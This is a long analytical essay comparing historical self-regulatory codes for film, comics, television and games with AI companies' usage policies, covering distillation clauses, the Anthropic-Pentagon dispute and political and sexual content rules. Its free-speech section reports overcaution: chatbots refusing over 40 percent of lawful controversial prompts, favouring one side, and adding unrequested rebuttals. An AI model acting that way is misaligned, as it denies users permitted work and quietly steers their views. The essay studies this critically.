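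OpenAI's current rule covers substitutes for its own products. Anthropic's broader rule prohibits using Claude's outputs to train any AI model without permission, and its policy includes no reason for this. A shop would apparently need permission to use Claude's answers to train a small program that sorts customers' emails, even though the program would not compete with anyone.

The security argument for these clauses is serious. A company that distils a model can copy much of its knowledge of chemistry without its safeguards against requests about nerve agents, and then release the new model's weights. Distillation can also pass a country's technical lead to a rival state. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek's models were already free to download.

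A clause written only for security, however, would concentrate on dangerous abilities and missing safeguards. It would apply to a copy whether or not the copy competed with the original, and it would not cover the shop's email program. Developers can reply that they cannot tell from a customer's questions what kind of model the customer is training, so a broad ban is easier to enforce. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's wording, but it works less well for a ban on substitutes, where the customer's offence is to compete. OpenAI might answer that a general-purpose rival is also the kind of copy most likely to have dangerous abilities.

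Developers do write such terms for commercial reasons alone. Klyman notes that Alibaba released one model, Qwen-VL, under a licence that restricted its use by companies with more than 100 million users and banned training on its outputs. These terms protected Alibaba against its largest potential rivals, but the model had no usage policy and Alibaba listed no harmful uses.

Commercial motives probably explain the wording of most rival-training clauses, but security is a good reason to have some version of them. The developer alone decides who gets an exception, so it could allow a friendly partner to do what it forbids a competitor. The NAB's limits had a legal weakness that these clauses lack, because competing stations had agreed on them. Antitrust law is much stricter about agreements between competitors than about terms each company sets for itself. Twenty-two similar clauses are not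 evidence of an agreement, since each developer has the same reason to want such a clause.

### Governments

In 1974 Congress directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses television stations, to report on what it was doing to protect children from violent programmes. The FCC's chairman, Richard Wiley, believed that the First Amendment ruled out formal regulation. He also doubted that anyone could write a sensible rule, since a strict ban on violence would prohibit showing the crocodile eating Captain Hook in *Peter Pan*. He decided to get the broadcasters to restrict violent programmes themselves.

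*It's All in the Family*, a 1978 law review note, traces the campaign using evidence from the lawsuit that resulted. An aide to Wiley asked the NAB to strengthen its code, and the NAB declined. In October Wiley told Illinois broadcasters that if self-regulation failed, the government might have to act "whether you like it or whether I like it". In November he met executives from the three networks and raised the possibility of a policy statement on sex and violence and of changes to licence renewal forms, steps he thought unconstitutional. Writers, independent stations and citizens' groups were not invited.

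All three networks had agreed by early January 1975. CBS at first agreed only on the condition that the NAB change its code, which would have bound its competitors too. The NAB adopted the rule in April. From that autumn, it barred programmes unsuitable for a general family audience from the first hour of the networks' evening schedule and the hour before it. CBS moved *All in the Family*, a comedy full of arguments about race, sex and politics, to a later time.

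Television writers and producers sued, as did Tandem Productions, which made *All in the Family* and expected to lose money on repeats. In *Writers Guild of America, West v. FCC* (1976), a federal judge in California ruled for them. The judge held that broadcasters could adopt a family hour, even one an official had suggested, if they did so on their own judgement and not to escape a threat of regulation. The judge said the FCC had "no right to launch orchestrated campaigns to pressure broadcasters", and held the networks and the NAB liable to Tandem for damages.

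A federal appeals court set the ruling aside in 1979, a fact that later accounts often omit. The court held that the trial court should have let the FCC consider the complaint first, and it sent the claims against the government to the commission without finding that Wiley had behaved properly. In 1983 the FCC, under a different chairman, made the final decision on its own conduct and concluded that it had not coerced anyone. The case therefore left no binding precedent against this kind of pressure.

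The Family Viewing Hour served its stated purpose quite well. It was meant to keep adult material away from children, and it moved that material to a time when fewer children were watching. One research group found that the share of programmes with violence fell in 1977, the year after the ruling, but that violence in the former family hour rose, which hints that the policy had worked. This evidence covers a single season, and researchers disagreed about how to count violence. The objection is about control, because an official used private meetings to obtain a rule that he believed he had no power to make, and the people whose work it restricted had no part in writing it.

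Governments can also influence AI companies as customers. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models must not favour. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures.

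The order concerns how a model answers, so it affects model behaviour policies more than usage policies. A buyer may specify what it wants to buy, and a company that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else, an option that a television station with a federal licence did not have. Still, the order's stated purpose is neutrality, and the only ideology it singles out is one the president's party opposes. The officials who decide whether a model is neutral also work for the president. A company might change its public model to keep federal contracts, which would give everyone the government's version. Developers can avoid this by building separate models for government use, as Anthropic did in 2025 with Claude Gov.

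A much more serious dispute concerned Claude Gov. The clause that lets Anthropic tailor its restrictions for government customers applies only where Anthropic judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had such terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing either ban.

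In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do when they wrote surveillance law. On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers the armed forces and the second that they need it.

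Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with it, even on unrelated work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement statute | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
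| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Winner | Anthropic, on nearly all claims | The department, by two votes to one |
| Central finding | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism | The secretary stayed within his legal authority |

The judges also saw the risk differently. By the time of the California ruling, the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude once the military had installed it. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that Judge Gregory Katsas in Washington wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions". Both views could be right,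 because a company that cannot access an installed model can still train the next version to refuse certain orders. But every AI developer can do that, and the department did not label the others supply chain risks.

The government's best argument concerns who should decide how an army fights. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses. An elected government does have a better claim to make those decisions than Anthropic's managers.

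That argument justifies buying from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns, and the California court agreed that the department could choose among them. The argument is a much weaker justification for forbidding contractors to use Claude for work unrelated to the military. As with the Family Viewing Hour, officials could properly ask for the rules they wanted, and the problem is what they threatened to do to a company that refused. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic similarly argues that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

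Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court had not decided on the request as of 20 November. Under the September ruling, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defence work.

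## Whose moral views the rules fix in place

A content code turns somebody's moral views into rules that everyone working under it must follow until somebody changes the text. *The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1967)*, a website by David P. Hayes, reproduces the film code clause by clause and dates the changes. Comparing those dates with changes in law and opinion shows roughly how long a code can preserve a moral view.

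### What the film and comics codes prohibited

The Production Code of 1930 banned "miscegenation", which it defined as a sexual relationship between the white and black races. It also banned "sex perversion or any inference to it", a phrase that mainly meant homosexuality. Adultery could appear if the plot needed it, but a film could not justify it or make it attractive. Films could not win sympathy for criminals, defend revenge in a modern setting or show the details of a robbery. Maltby calls the result a "strict moral accountancy", in which characters had to suffer for their wrongdoing before the film ended.

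Comics publishers adopted their code on 26 October 1954, according to ComicsAlliance. Besides banning horror, it required good to defeat evil in every story. No comic could present police officers, judges or officials in a way that created disrespect for established authority. According to the text on the website History Matters, divorce also "shall not be treated humorously nor represented as desirable". Divorce was legal in every state by then, but read literally, the clause stopped a comic from showing a woman who was better off for divorcing a violent husband.

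The Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America's *The Don'ts and Be Carefuls* (1927) banned interracial couples and homosexuality before Daniel Lord, a Jesuit, wrote the 1930 film code, which repeated both bans. Maltby explains that a committee under Irving Thalberg, MGM's head of production, had compiled the 1927 list from what state and foreign censors were already cutting. The Catholic Church did not forbid interracial marriage, and in 1948 a Catholic couple, Andrea Perez and Sylvester Davis, overturned California's ban on it after arguing, among other things, that their church was willing to marry them. The code's racial clause therefore owed more to the industry's fear of the strictest censors than to Lord's religion.

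The same caution produced some rules that most people would now support. From November 1939 the Code advised studios to leave out ten ethnic slurs because they would offend audiences, particularly abroad.

### When the rules changed

The film industry revised its code often. *The Production Code of the Motion Picture Industry (1930-1968)* (Hayes, 2008) lists eleven dated changes between 1938 and 1961, followed by a complete rewrite in September 1966. Some of these changes made the Code stricter. In 1951, for example, the industry restored its ban on showing the drug trade, which it had relaxed in 1946, and banned abortion as a subject. From December 1956, films could hint at abortion if they condemned it, but nobody on screen could use the word.

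| Rule | In force | Law and opinion at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Film: no interracial couples | 1930 to December 1956 | About half the states still banned interracial marriage in 1956 |
| Film: no "sex perversion" | 1930 to October 1961 | Illinois became the first state to legalise private homosexual acts, in a law passed in 1961 |
| Comics: no vampires or werewolves | 1954 to 1971 | Television stations had shown old horror films since the 1950s |
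| Comics: no drug stories | 1954 to 1971, as an unwritten rule | The federal government wanted comics to warn children about drugs |

The film industry dropped its racial clause before most of its audience would have asked it to, so the two film rules do not fit the usual picture of a code decades behind the public. In a 1958 Gallup poll, only 4 percent of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people, and the Supreme Court did not strike down the remaining state bans on it until 1967.

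Films lagged much further behind the theatre. Lillian Hellman's play *The Children's Hour*, in which a pupil accuses two teachers of being lovers, opened on Broadway in 1934. When William Wyler filmed it in 1936 as *These Three*, the accusation became an affair between a woman and a man. He could not film the original plot until 1961. New York audiences had accepted the play 27 years earlier, but the PCA approved one version of a film for the whole country, so films everywhere had to suit the strictest places. Films may also influence what people think. If so, the Code helped slow the changes in opinion that we now naturally judge it by, though nobody can say by how much.

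The comics publishers' ban on drug stories shows that a rule doesn't have to be written down to last. The 1954 code did not mention drugs, but it prohibited anything contrary to its "spirit and intent" that offended good taste, according to *Tales from the Code* (2012) by the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund, which opposes censorship of comics. In 1970 the Department of Health, Education and Welfare asked Stan Lee of Marvel for a story about the dangers of drugs. Lee wrote one for *The Amazing Spider-Man* in which Peter Parker's friend Harry Osborn overdoses on pills. The code's reviewers refused to approve the story simply because it involved drugs, and Marvel published the three issues in 1971 without the seal.

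The association had already begun to relax its code that January, when it allowed vampires and werewolves in the tradition of classic literature and let stories include corrupt officials if they were punished. After the Spider-Man story, it also let comics show drug addiction as long as they presented it as a vicious habit. By the next full revision, in 1989, many comics readers were adults. In the preamble, the Comics Magazine Association of America (1989) acknowledged that comics and almost every other part of American life had changed over three decades, but kept its commitment to "decent and wholesome comic books for children".

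### How much films and comics changed

The date a rule ended doesn't show how much it had changed what people saw, and historians have mostly argued about that from examples. According to Maltby, many accounts of daring Hollywood before 1934 rest on about twenty-five films, roughly 1 percent of the features released between 1930 and 1934. These films include the comedies of the Marx Brothers and Mae West and three famous gangster films. Maltby accepts that films from the early and late 1930s differ but finds that they changed gradually rather than suddenly in July 1934.

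The best early count of film themes ends in 1930, too early to settle the question. For one of the Payne Fund studies, the education researcher Edgar Dale classified 1,500 films from 1920, 1925 and 1930 by their main theme. About three-quarters were chiefly about love, sex or crime. The Code did not ban any of these themes, and a romance could comply with every clause, so even a matching count for 1935 might not have shown most of what Breen did. His objections to *The Lady Eve*, for example, were about where a couple embraced and what a line implied.

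A more useful study would take random samples of films from before and after July 1934 and have people rate scenes without knowing the year. It would still have to separate the PCA's effect from the effects of the economic recovery, the existing state censors and the studios' growing skill with sound. Comparing the films with novels or plays from the same years would help, since the Code applied only to films.

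It is also hard to say how much the comics code reduced the number of titles on sale. That number fell by more than half in the two years after publishers adopted the code, but families were also buying their first television sets, and distributors had turned against comics before the code existed. The code's effect on covers is much clearer. It very probably removed severed heads from them, since reviewers checked every page.

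### Sexual content in AI policies

AI companies have adopted some moral views that are nearly the opposite of those in the older codes. Anthropic's current usage policy forbids promoting discrimination on grounds including race, sexual orientation and caste. The Comics Code protected officials from disrespect, whereas Anthropic forbids customers from using Claude to identify content for a government to censor.

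Anthropic has been strict about sexual content from the start. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited pornography, content "meant for sexual gratification" and erotic chats. The June 2024 version instead prohibited depictions of sex acts, content about fetishes or fantasies, depictions of incest or bestiality, and erotic chats. The November 2026 policy keeps these four prohibitions word for word. The newer wording is stricter in one way, because it no longer depends on the content's purpose. A love scene in a serious novel can depict a sex act without being meant for gratification, and the section makes no exception for literature.

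Anthropic did loosen its rules on violence over the same period. Its June 2024 rules prohibited users from depicting graphic violence, gratuitous gore or sexual violence, whereas the current rules prohibit promoting, trivialising or glorifying them. As written, the rules therefore let a novelist have Claude describe a murder in detail but not sex between a married couple. Anthropic may have commercial reasons, since most of its revenue comes from businesses, which have little use for erotica. But the rules treat depictions of sex as less acceptable than depictions of killing, and many readers would rank them the other way round.

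OpenAI's usage policies have no general ban on sexual content for adults, but a user who asks ChatGPT for erotica may break no rule and still be refused. The February 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's policy on model behaviour, ruled out erotica except in suitable contexts such as creative writing. In October 2025 Sam Altman said ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from that December. OpenAI missed that date, said it expected to introduce the feature in the first quarter of 2026, and then delayed it again.

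### Political content in AI policies

Anthropic has changed its political rules much more than its sexual ones. Rijo counts five versions of Anthropic's usage policy since September 2023, and Anthropic says it refined the political restrictions in each new version. The table omits the 26 June 2024 version.

| In force from | Rule on political content |
|---|---|
| 15 September 2023 | Businesses may not campaign, lobby or engage in political advocacy |
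| 6 June 2024 | No user may promote a candidate, party, issue or position, or lobby officials |
| 15 September 2025 | No deception, disruption or personalised targeting of voters |
| 12 November 2026 | No deception, intimidation or disruption, but no separate ban on personalised targeting |

The June 2024 rule was so broad that, taken literally, it prohibited a parent from using Claude to write to a senator about school lunches. When Anthropic narrowed the rule fifteen months later, the company said it had been cautious because nobody knew how AI-generated content would affect elections. Users had since complained that the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing.

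Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75 percent of American conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, while requests that violated the current election rules appeared in about 0.002 percent. The second figure is very imprecise because it could represent as few as five conversations in the sample. Political conversations still appear to outnumber violations by more than a thousand to one, so how Claude discusses politics affects far more people than the list of banned uses does.

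Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic has trained Claude to be politically even-handed since early 2024, well before the White House's order against "woke AI". During training, the company rewards answers that treat different political views with equal depth. It also puts instructions on neutrality in the system prompt, the text that an AI company adds to every conversation in its app.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95 percent and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96 percent on a test of even-handedness. A model loses marks if, for example, it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. Anthropic designed the test and graded its own models, but it published the method and the questions so others could repeat the test. The scores measure how equally the models treated the views Anthropic chose to include,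 but they can't show whether it left out a view it should have included. Anthropic also did not break the scores down by language.

### The Future of Free Speech studies

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank based at Vanderbilt University that campaigns for freedom of expression, has made two broader comparisons. The first, *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2024), examined the policies of six chatbots as collected on 8 January 2024: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, AI21 Labs Chat, Cohere's Coral and Inflection's Pi. It compared the policies with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that allows governments to restrict speech only for specified purposes and no more than necessary. The treaty does not bind companies, so a policy that fails this test may still be legal.

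All six policies failed the test. None clearly defined disinformation or precisely identified the groups that its hate speech rules protected. The researchers also thought the companies had things the wrong way round, because their hate speech rules seemed stricter than those of social media companies. One reason to restrict hateful speech is that it may reach a large audience, but a chatbot's answer initially reaches one person, while social media users publish to the world.

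The researchers then tested the chatbots with lawful but controversial statements, such as that transgender women should not compete in women's tournaments or that white Protestants hold too much power in the United States. They asked for the main arguments for each statement and for Facebook posts supporting and opposing it. The chatbots refused more than 40 percent of the prompts, and on some subjects they would generally write for one side but not the other. A user who wanted the refused side would have faced something like the PCA's demand for compensating moral values. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama call this part of their evidence anecdotal.

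In a larger follow-up, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) put 64 prompts to each of eight models, on themes including human rights, misinformation and elections. They also scored each company on its policies, its openness about training, what it tells users about moderation, and its support for media literacy and different languages. The overall score combines all these measures.

| Model | Company | Overall score, percent |
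|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 65.2 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 60.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 58.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 58.4 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | 57.9 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | Mistral AI | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | 21.9 |

The scores combine weighted categories, so they are not refusal rates. The models from xAI, Meta and Mistral answered the prompts most openly, but Meta came fifth overall and Mistral sixth. Only 2.4 points separate second place from fifth, so a small change in how the researchers weighted the categories could reorder the middle of the table. The low scores of the two Chinese models are clearer. Alibaba's model systematically refused the prompts. The researchers attribute both models' weak results to Chinese law, so the moral views in these models are largely the government's.

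Outright refusals had become rare by 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose chatbots were in both studies, had all improved noticeably. The studies tested different models with similar but not identical exercises, so they show the direction of the change much more reliably than its size. Some subtler steering remained, as models sometimes answered a request with arguments against it, and most were more likely to set out an argument in the abstract than to write it as a social media post for the user.

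Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues conclude that companies' design choices largely explain the differences, since the models probably learned from much the same text. That is plausible, especially because refusals fell so quickly. But they also found that no company discloses its training data, so outsiders cannot check how similar the data are.

### Whether AI policies will fix today's morals

A few companies supply most of the world's chatbots, which raises the worry that they will preserve current moral views after people would otherwise have moved on. These companies train their models on similar text by similar methods and offer them in countries with very different ideas about sex, religion and authority. The PCA regulated films, whereas people use chatbots for love letters, sermons, school essays and political speeches. If most chatbots avoid the same opinion or argue against it, people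 may meet fewer good arguments for it. Developers may then train new models partly on text that older models wrote, which could pass on the same preferences.

People who are less worried can point out that the companies revise their policies every year, disagree with each other and let users adjust their products. But frequent revision can leave particular rules untouched. The film industry amended its code eight times between 1938 and 1949 without changing the ban on interracial couples, and Anthropic has rewritten much of its policy since June 2024 without changing a word of its four sexual prohibitions. A better test is whether a company will reconsider a particular rule when people object to it. Anthropic did so on politics within fifteen months, much faster than either of the older industries usually did.

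Differences between companies are a better safeguard, because if one model refuses a writer's request, the writer can try another. But this protects people only where the companies differ. In 2024, most of the six chatbots restricted their answers substantially, and on some subjects they tended to favour the same side.

Users can tell a chatbot to argue a position or change its tone, and businesses can give it standing instructions, but neither can remove the developer's own prohibitions this way. Many people probably never change these settings, so most users will get the default answer, including those who don't know that the developer chose it.

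The moral views that are hardest to change may be the ones no company has written down. Anyone can quote a written rule and campaign against it, and historians can date its repeal. But a model can also acquire habits in training that its developer may not have intended, such as adding an unrequested rebuttal whenever someone defends an unpopular view. Such a habit appears only as a pattern across many answers, so critics have no text to quote or seek to change.

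Habits can also outlast the rules that produced them. Maltby writes that Hollywood had completely absorbed the Code's conventions by 1939, and studios did not drop them all when the text changed. *Island in the Sun* (1957) paired Harry Belafonte with Joan Fontaine just after the industry lifted its ban on depicting interracial relationships, but their characters never kiss. An AI company that relaxes a rule may likewise have to retrain its model before users notice much difference. Older copies of an open-weight model keep their original behavior unless someone retrains them.

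Anthropic's election tests show that a company can reverse a habit quickly when it knows what to look for. The April 2026 tests paired 300 harmful requests with 300 legitimate ones, including requests to create campaign content. Anthropic had banned that use less than two years earlier, but a model now lost marks for refusing it. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 requests and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 percent. But a company can't test for a habit that nobody has noticed. Outside researchers are more likely to find such habits, particularly if they test in many languages and don't share the developers' assumptions. Anthropic is working with The Future of Free Speech and two other organisations on a wider review of how models handle free expression.

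## Whether a voluntary code keeps legislation away

A company that writes its own content rules usually hopes to avoid legislation. Economists have tried to work out when this should succeed, and their reasoning fits the older codes fairly well, including some that failed to prevent a law.

### When a law is still worth seeking

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) describes a contest in which companies first decide how far to restrain themselves, and the public then decides whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning takes effort and money, because people have to find each other, learn the subject and lobby. They will do it only if the law would add enough to what the companies already do.

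The public campaigns for a law if the law's value to the public (B), minus the value of companies' voluntary steps (V), is greater than the cost of winning the law (C). If a law is worth 10 and costs 4 to win, a campaign brings a net gain of 6 when companies do nothing. If companies take voluntary steps worth 6, the law would add only 4, which equals the cost of winning it, so the public gains nothing by campaigning.

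A scandal can upset this balance. When the problem is front-page news, campaigners no longer have to explain it or find supporters, so the effort of campaigning may fall from 4 to 1. The law would still add 4, so a campaign now brings a net gain of 3. To remove that gain, companies would have to raise the value of their voluntary steps from 6 to 9 before the legislature votes.

| Situation | Value of the law | Value of voluntary steps | What the law would add | Cost of winning it | Net gain from a campaign |
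|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No voluntary steps | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Just enough voluntary steps | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A scandal lowers the cost | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Companies respond by doing more | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The steps turn out to be worth only 2 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The public loses nothing by accepting the voluntary steps in the second row, because it gets 6 from them, the same as it would have got from the law after paying for the campaign. The companies do less than the law would have required and avoid the expense of fighting it. Maxwell and colleagues work out conditions under which this kind of bargain leaves nobody worse off. The companies discourage a campaign by making the public better off, whereas a dominant firm usually discourages a new competitor by making the market less attractive to enter.

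American companies reduced their releases of toxic chemicals more when membership of conservation groups had grown, which economists have treated as a sign of a greater threat of regulation. This suggests that the threat led companies to act, but people who join conservation groups may also complain to factories directly, which could explain some of the reductions.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested the idea in experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined, and the 2017 working paper had reported it only when nearly all of them did. The experiments measured what people wanted, not what legislatures passed, and people may feel differently about pollution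 than about a child's death. But if the result applies to AI, companies' separate policies should protect them less from legislation than a shared code protected Hollywood.

A voluntary step can also postpone a law without preventing it. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model the contest among companies, activists and a regulator over time and find that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. A regulator who thinks that companies may fix a problem themselves has a reason to wait. The model also suggests that activists' pressure can backfire when a regulator is active. Companies then restrain themselves to keep the regulator away, and activists end up worse off than they would be without private campaigns. If no regulator is active, companies restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott, and activists gain.

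### Film and comics

Congress never created a federal film censor. The dates weaken the case for crediting the Production Code with this, though its defenders could reasonably do so. Paulson notes that a House committee held hearings in 1925 and 1926 on a proposed Federal Motion Picture Commission, and that a separate campaign for federal legislation began in 1928 with the support of the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst. Neither had produced a law when the industry adopted the Code in 1930, and no state had set up a major new censorship board since the Massachusetts referendum of 1922. The Code more plausibly prevented a law in 1934, when federal regulation was a real possibility.

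The Code did not get rid of the existing state boards, and four of them demanded cuts to *The Lady Eve* after Breen had approved it. Maxwell's model concerns laws that supporters still have to organise and lobby for. Reformers in Pennsylvania and Ohio had already won their laws, so the industry would have had to organise and lobby for repeal. Maryland's board survived until 1981, thirteen years after the Code ended. Paulson credits the age ratings of 1968 with hastening the end of the remaining local boards and discouraging new laws. The ratings may have helped, but by then the courts had been cutting back the boards' powers for sixteen years.

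Comics publishers had less success with the states. Several months after they adopted their code, a New York legislative committee held a hearing at which Fredric Wertham waved a bullwhip and a throwing knife. Both came from an advertisement in a comic with the code's seal, according to Comics Forum's *"Operation Clean-Up" and After* (2013). Charles Murphy, the code's administrator, showed whip advertisements he had rejected and asked for understanding while his office was "in the growing-up process". The committee promised to cooperate with him. He and the committee then each confirmed that a catalogue selling knives and whips to children had advertised in 47 comics.

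Murphy cancelled the advertisements, but the committee called the industry "completely irresponsible" and proposed four bills. One made it a crime to publish a comic with "crime", "sex", "horror" or "terror" in its title. The publishers' code already banned "horror" and "terror" from titles, so the bill would turn part of the code into criminal law. Murphy had refused to support this, and he and the publishers' president begged the legislature to give self-regulation a fair trial.

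All four bills passed. Thomas Dewey, governor until the end of 1954, had repeatedly vetoed similar measures. His successor, Averell Harriman, signed the comics bill in May 1955, along with one on selling obscene publications to minors. Offenders faced a fine of up to $500, a year in prison, or both. Time's *Horror Comics (Contd.)* reported that New York had tried six months of voluntary self-censorship and decided it was not enough.

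In the model's terms, the whip showed that the code was worth less than the publishers had said, and the change of governor made a law easier to enact. The code may also have strengthened the case for legislation because it looked like an admission that comics were dangerous. In November 1954, a few weeks after the publishers announced the code, Gallup found that 70 percent of Americans thought comics were partly to blame for teenage crime. Comics Forum suggests that the visible seal of approval reinforced this belief among some critics.

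By July 1955 twelve states, including New York, had banned crime, horror or sex comics or restricted their sale to adults. Bills had failed in nine others and were pending in three. The code might explain the nine failures, but so might *Winters*, the 1948 ruling that had struck down New York's earlier law on crime magazines. Courts later struck down some of the newer comics laws, including a Los Angeles County ban on selling crime comics to minors, which California's highest court rejected in 1959.

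The code looks more successful at the federal level. In March 1955 the Senate subcommittee rejected "all suggestions of governmental censorship" and left the industry to regulate itself (Library of Congress, 2022). It also declined to recommend a law against tie-in sales, in which wholesalers made newsagents take comics along with the magazines they wanted, because it thought antitrust law already covered the practice. But the subcommittee's chairman had said at the start of the hearings that he had no fixed idea that new legislation was needed. Paulson finds that hearings on entertainment rarely lead to laws, so the absence of a federal law is weak evidence that the code prevented one.

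### Television and games

The NAB's television code limited advertising in children's programmes to nine and a half minutes an hour at weekends and twelve on weekdays. Seven years after the NAB dropped the code, Congress passed the Children's Television Act of 1990, which set the limits at ten and a half minutes an hour at weekends and twelve on weekdays. The law also required the Federal Communications Commission to consider, when renewing a station's licence, whether the station had served children's educational needs.

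Among the older cases, this is about the closest to an experiment. While the code was in force, a law on advertising minutes would have added little, and after the code ended, Congress wrote nearly the same limits into law. However, the Commission had also dropped its own guidelines on children's advertising in 1984, and the law was partly a reaction to that.

Legislation on television violence came before the industry's ratings code. Broadcasters worried that agreeing on common standards could bring another antitrust suit, so in 1990 Congress gave them a three-year exemption to discuss violence together, but they did not produce a rating system. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 then required most new television sets to contain a V-chip, a device that lets parents block programmes by rating. Because the chip is useless without ratings, this requirement put pressure on the industry to create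 them. The act gave it a year to devise its own before the government would step in with recommendations, and the industry introduced its ratings in January 1997.

The video game industry's ratings are the best example of a code that prevented a federal law. Once the industry had them, Senator Lieberman's bill would have added almost nothing, and Congress has never passed a law on rating games.

Several states were not satisfied with the industry's own ratings. In October 2005, California's governor signed a law that banned the sale or rental of violent games to minors, set a fine of up to $1,000, and required an "18" label on the box. The scandal over the hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* had broken three months earlier. It wasn't directly relevant to a law about violence, but it had given people a reason to doubt the industry's labels. Federal Trade Commission tests gave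 them another by showing that shops still often sold Mature games to teenagers.

The industry sued before California's law took effect, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for five justices that the First Amendment protects games because they communicate ideas, as books and films do. A state may restrict a few traditional categories of speech, such as obscenity, but obscenity covers sex, not violence, and a legislature can't add a category just because it thinks some speech is harmful. California therefore had to show that its law was narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest.

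California said the law served two interests, preventing harm to children and helping parents. The studies it cited did not prove that games made minors aggressive, and the effects they did find were small and much like those of Saturday morning cartoons, which the state had not restricted. The Court found that the voluntary rating system already met most of parents' need for help. Inside ALEC's *Game Over for Video Game Censorship* (2011) quotes Scalia's statement that filling the "remaining modest gap" in parents' control could hardly be a compelling interest.

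Inside ALEC, the magazine of a group of conservative state legislators and businesses, concludes that the success of self-regulation obviously influenced the majority. That seems right but incomplete. The ratings were relevant only to the argument about parents, and the Court's other reasons would probably have defeated the law even if the industry had never rated a game. The two justices who agreed with the result but not with Scalia's reasoning would have struck the law down as too vague. The ratings also hadn't stopped California from passing it.

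*Brown* also shows that the simple model leaves out the chance that a law will survive in court. If a law worth 10 has a one-in-five chance of surviving, it is worth only 2 on average, and a campaign that costs 4 makes no sense even when companies do nothing. Yet legislators kept passing game laws after federal courts had blocked similar ones in Illinois, Michigan and Minnesota. A legislator can gain votes by passing a popular law, even if it never takes effect.

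### Pledges and laws on AI since 2023

AI companies have made promises and faced new laws more or less in alternation.

| Date | Voluntary steps | Laws and other official action |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies make commitments to the White House | |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks | |
| August 2024 | | The European Union's AI Act enters into force |
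| September 2024 | | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks |
| May 2025 | | Take It Down Act |
| July 2025 | Companies begin signing the EU's code of practice | The US Senate rejects a freeze on state AI laws |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | California enacts SB 53 |
| October 2025 | | California enacts SB 243 |
| December 2025 | | New York enacts the RAISE Act; Trump signs an order against state AI laws |
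| July 2026 | | Illinois enacts SB 315 |
| September 2026 | White House accord | |
| October 2026 | | Eight states sue OpenAI |

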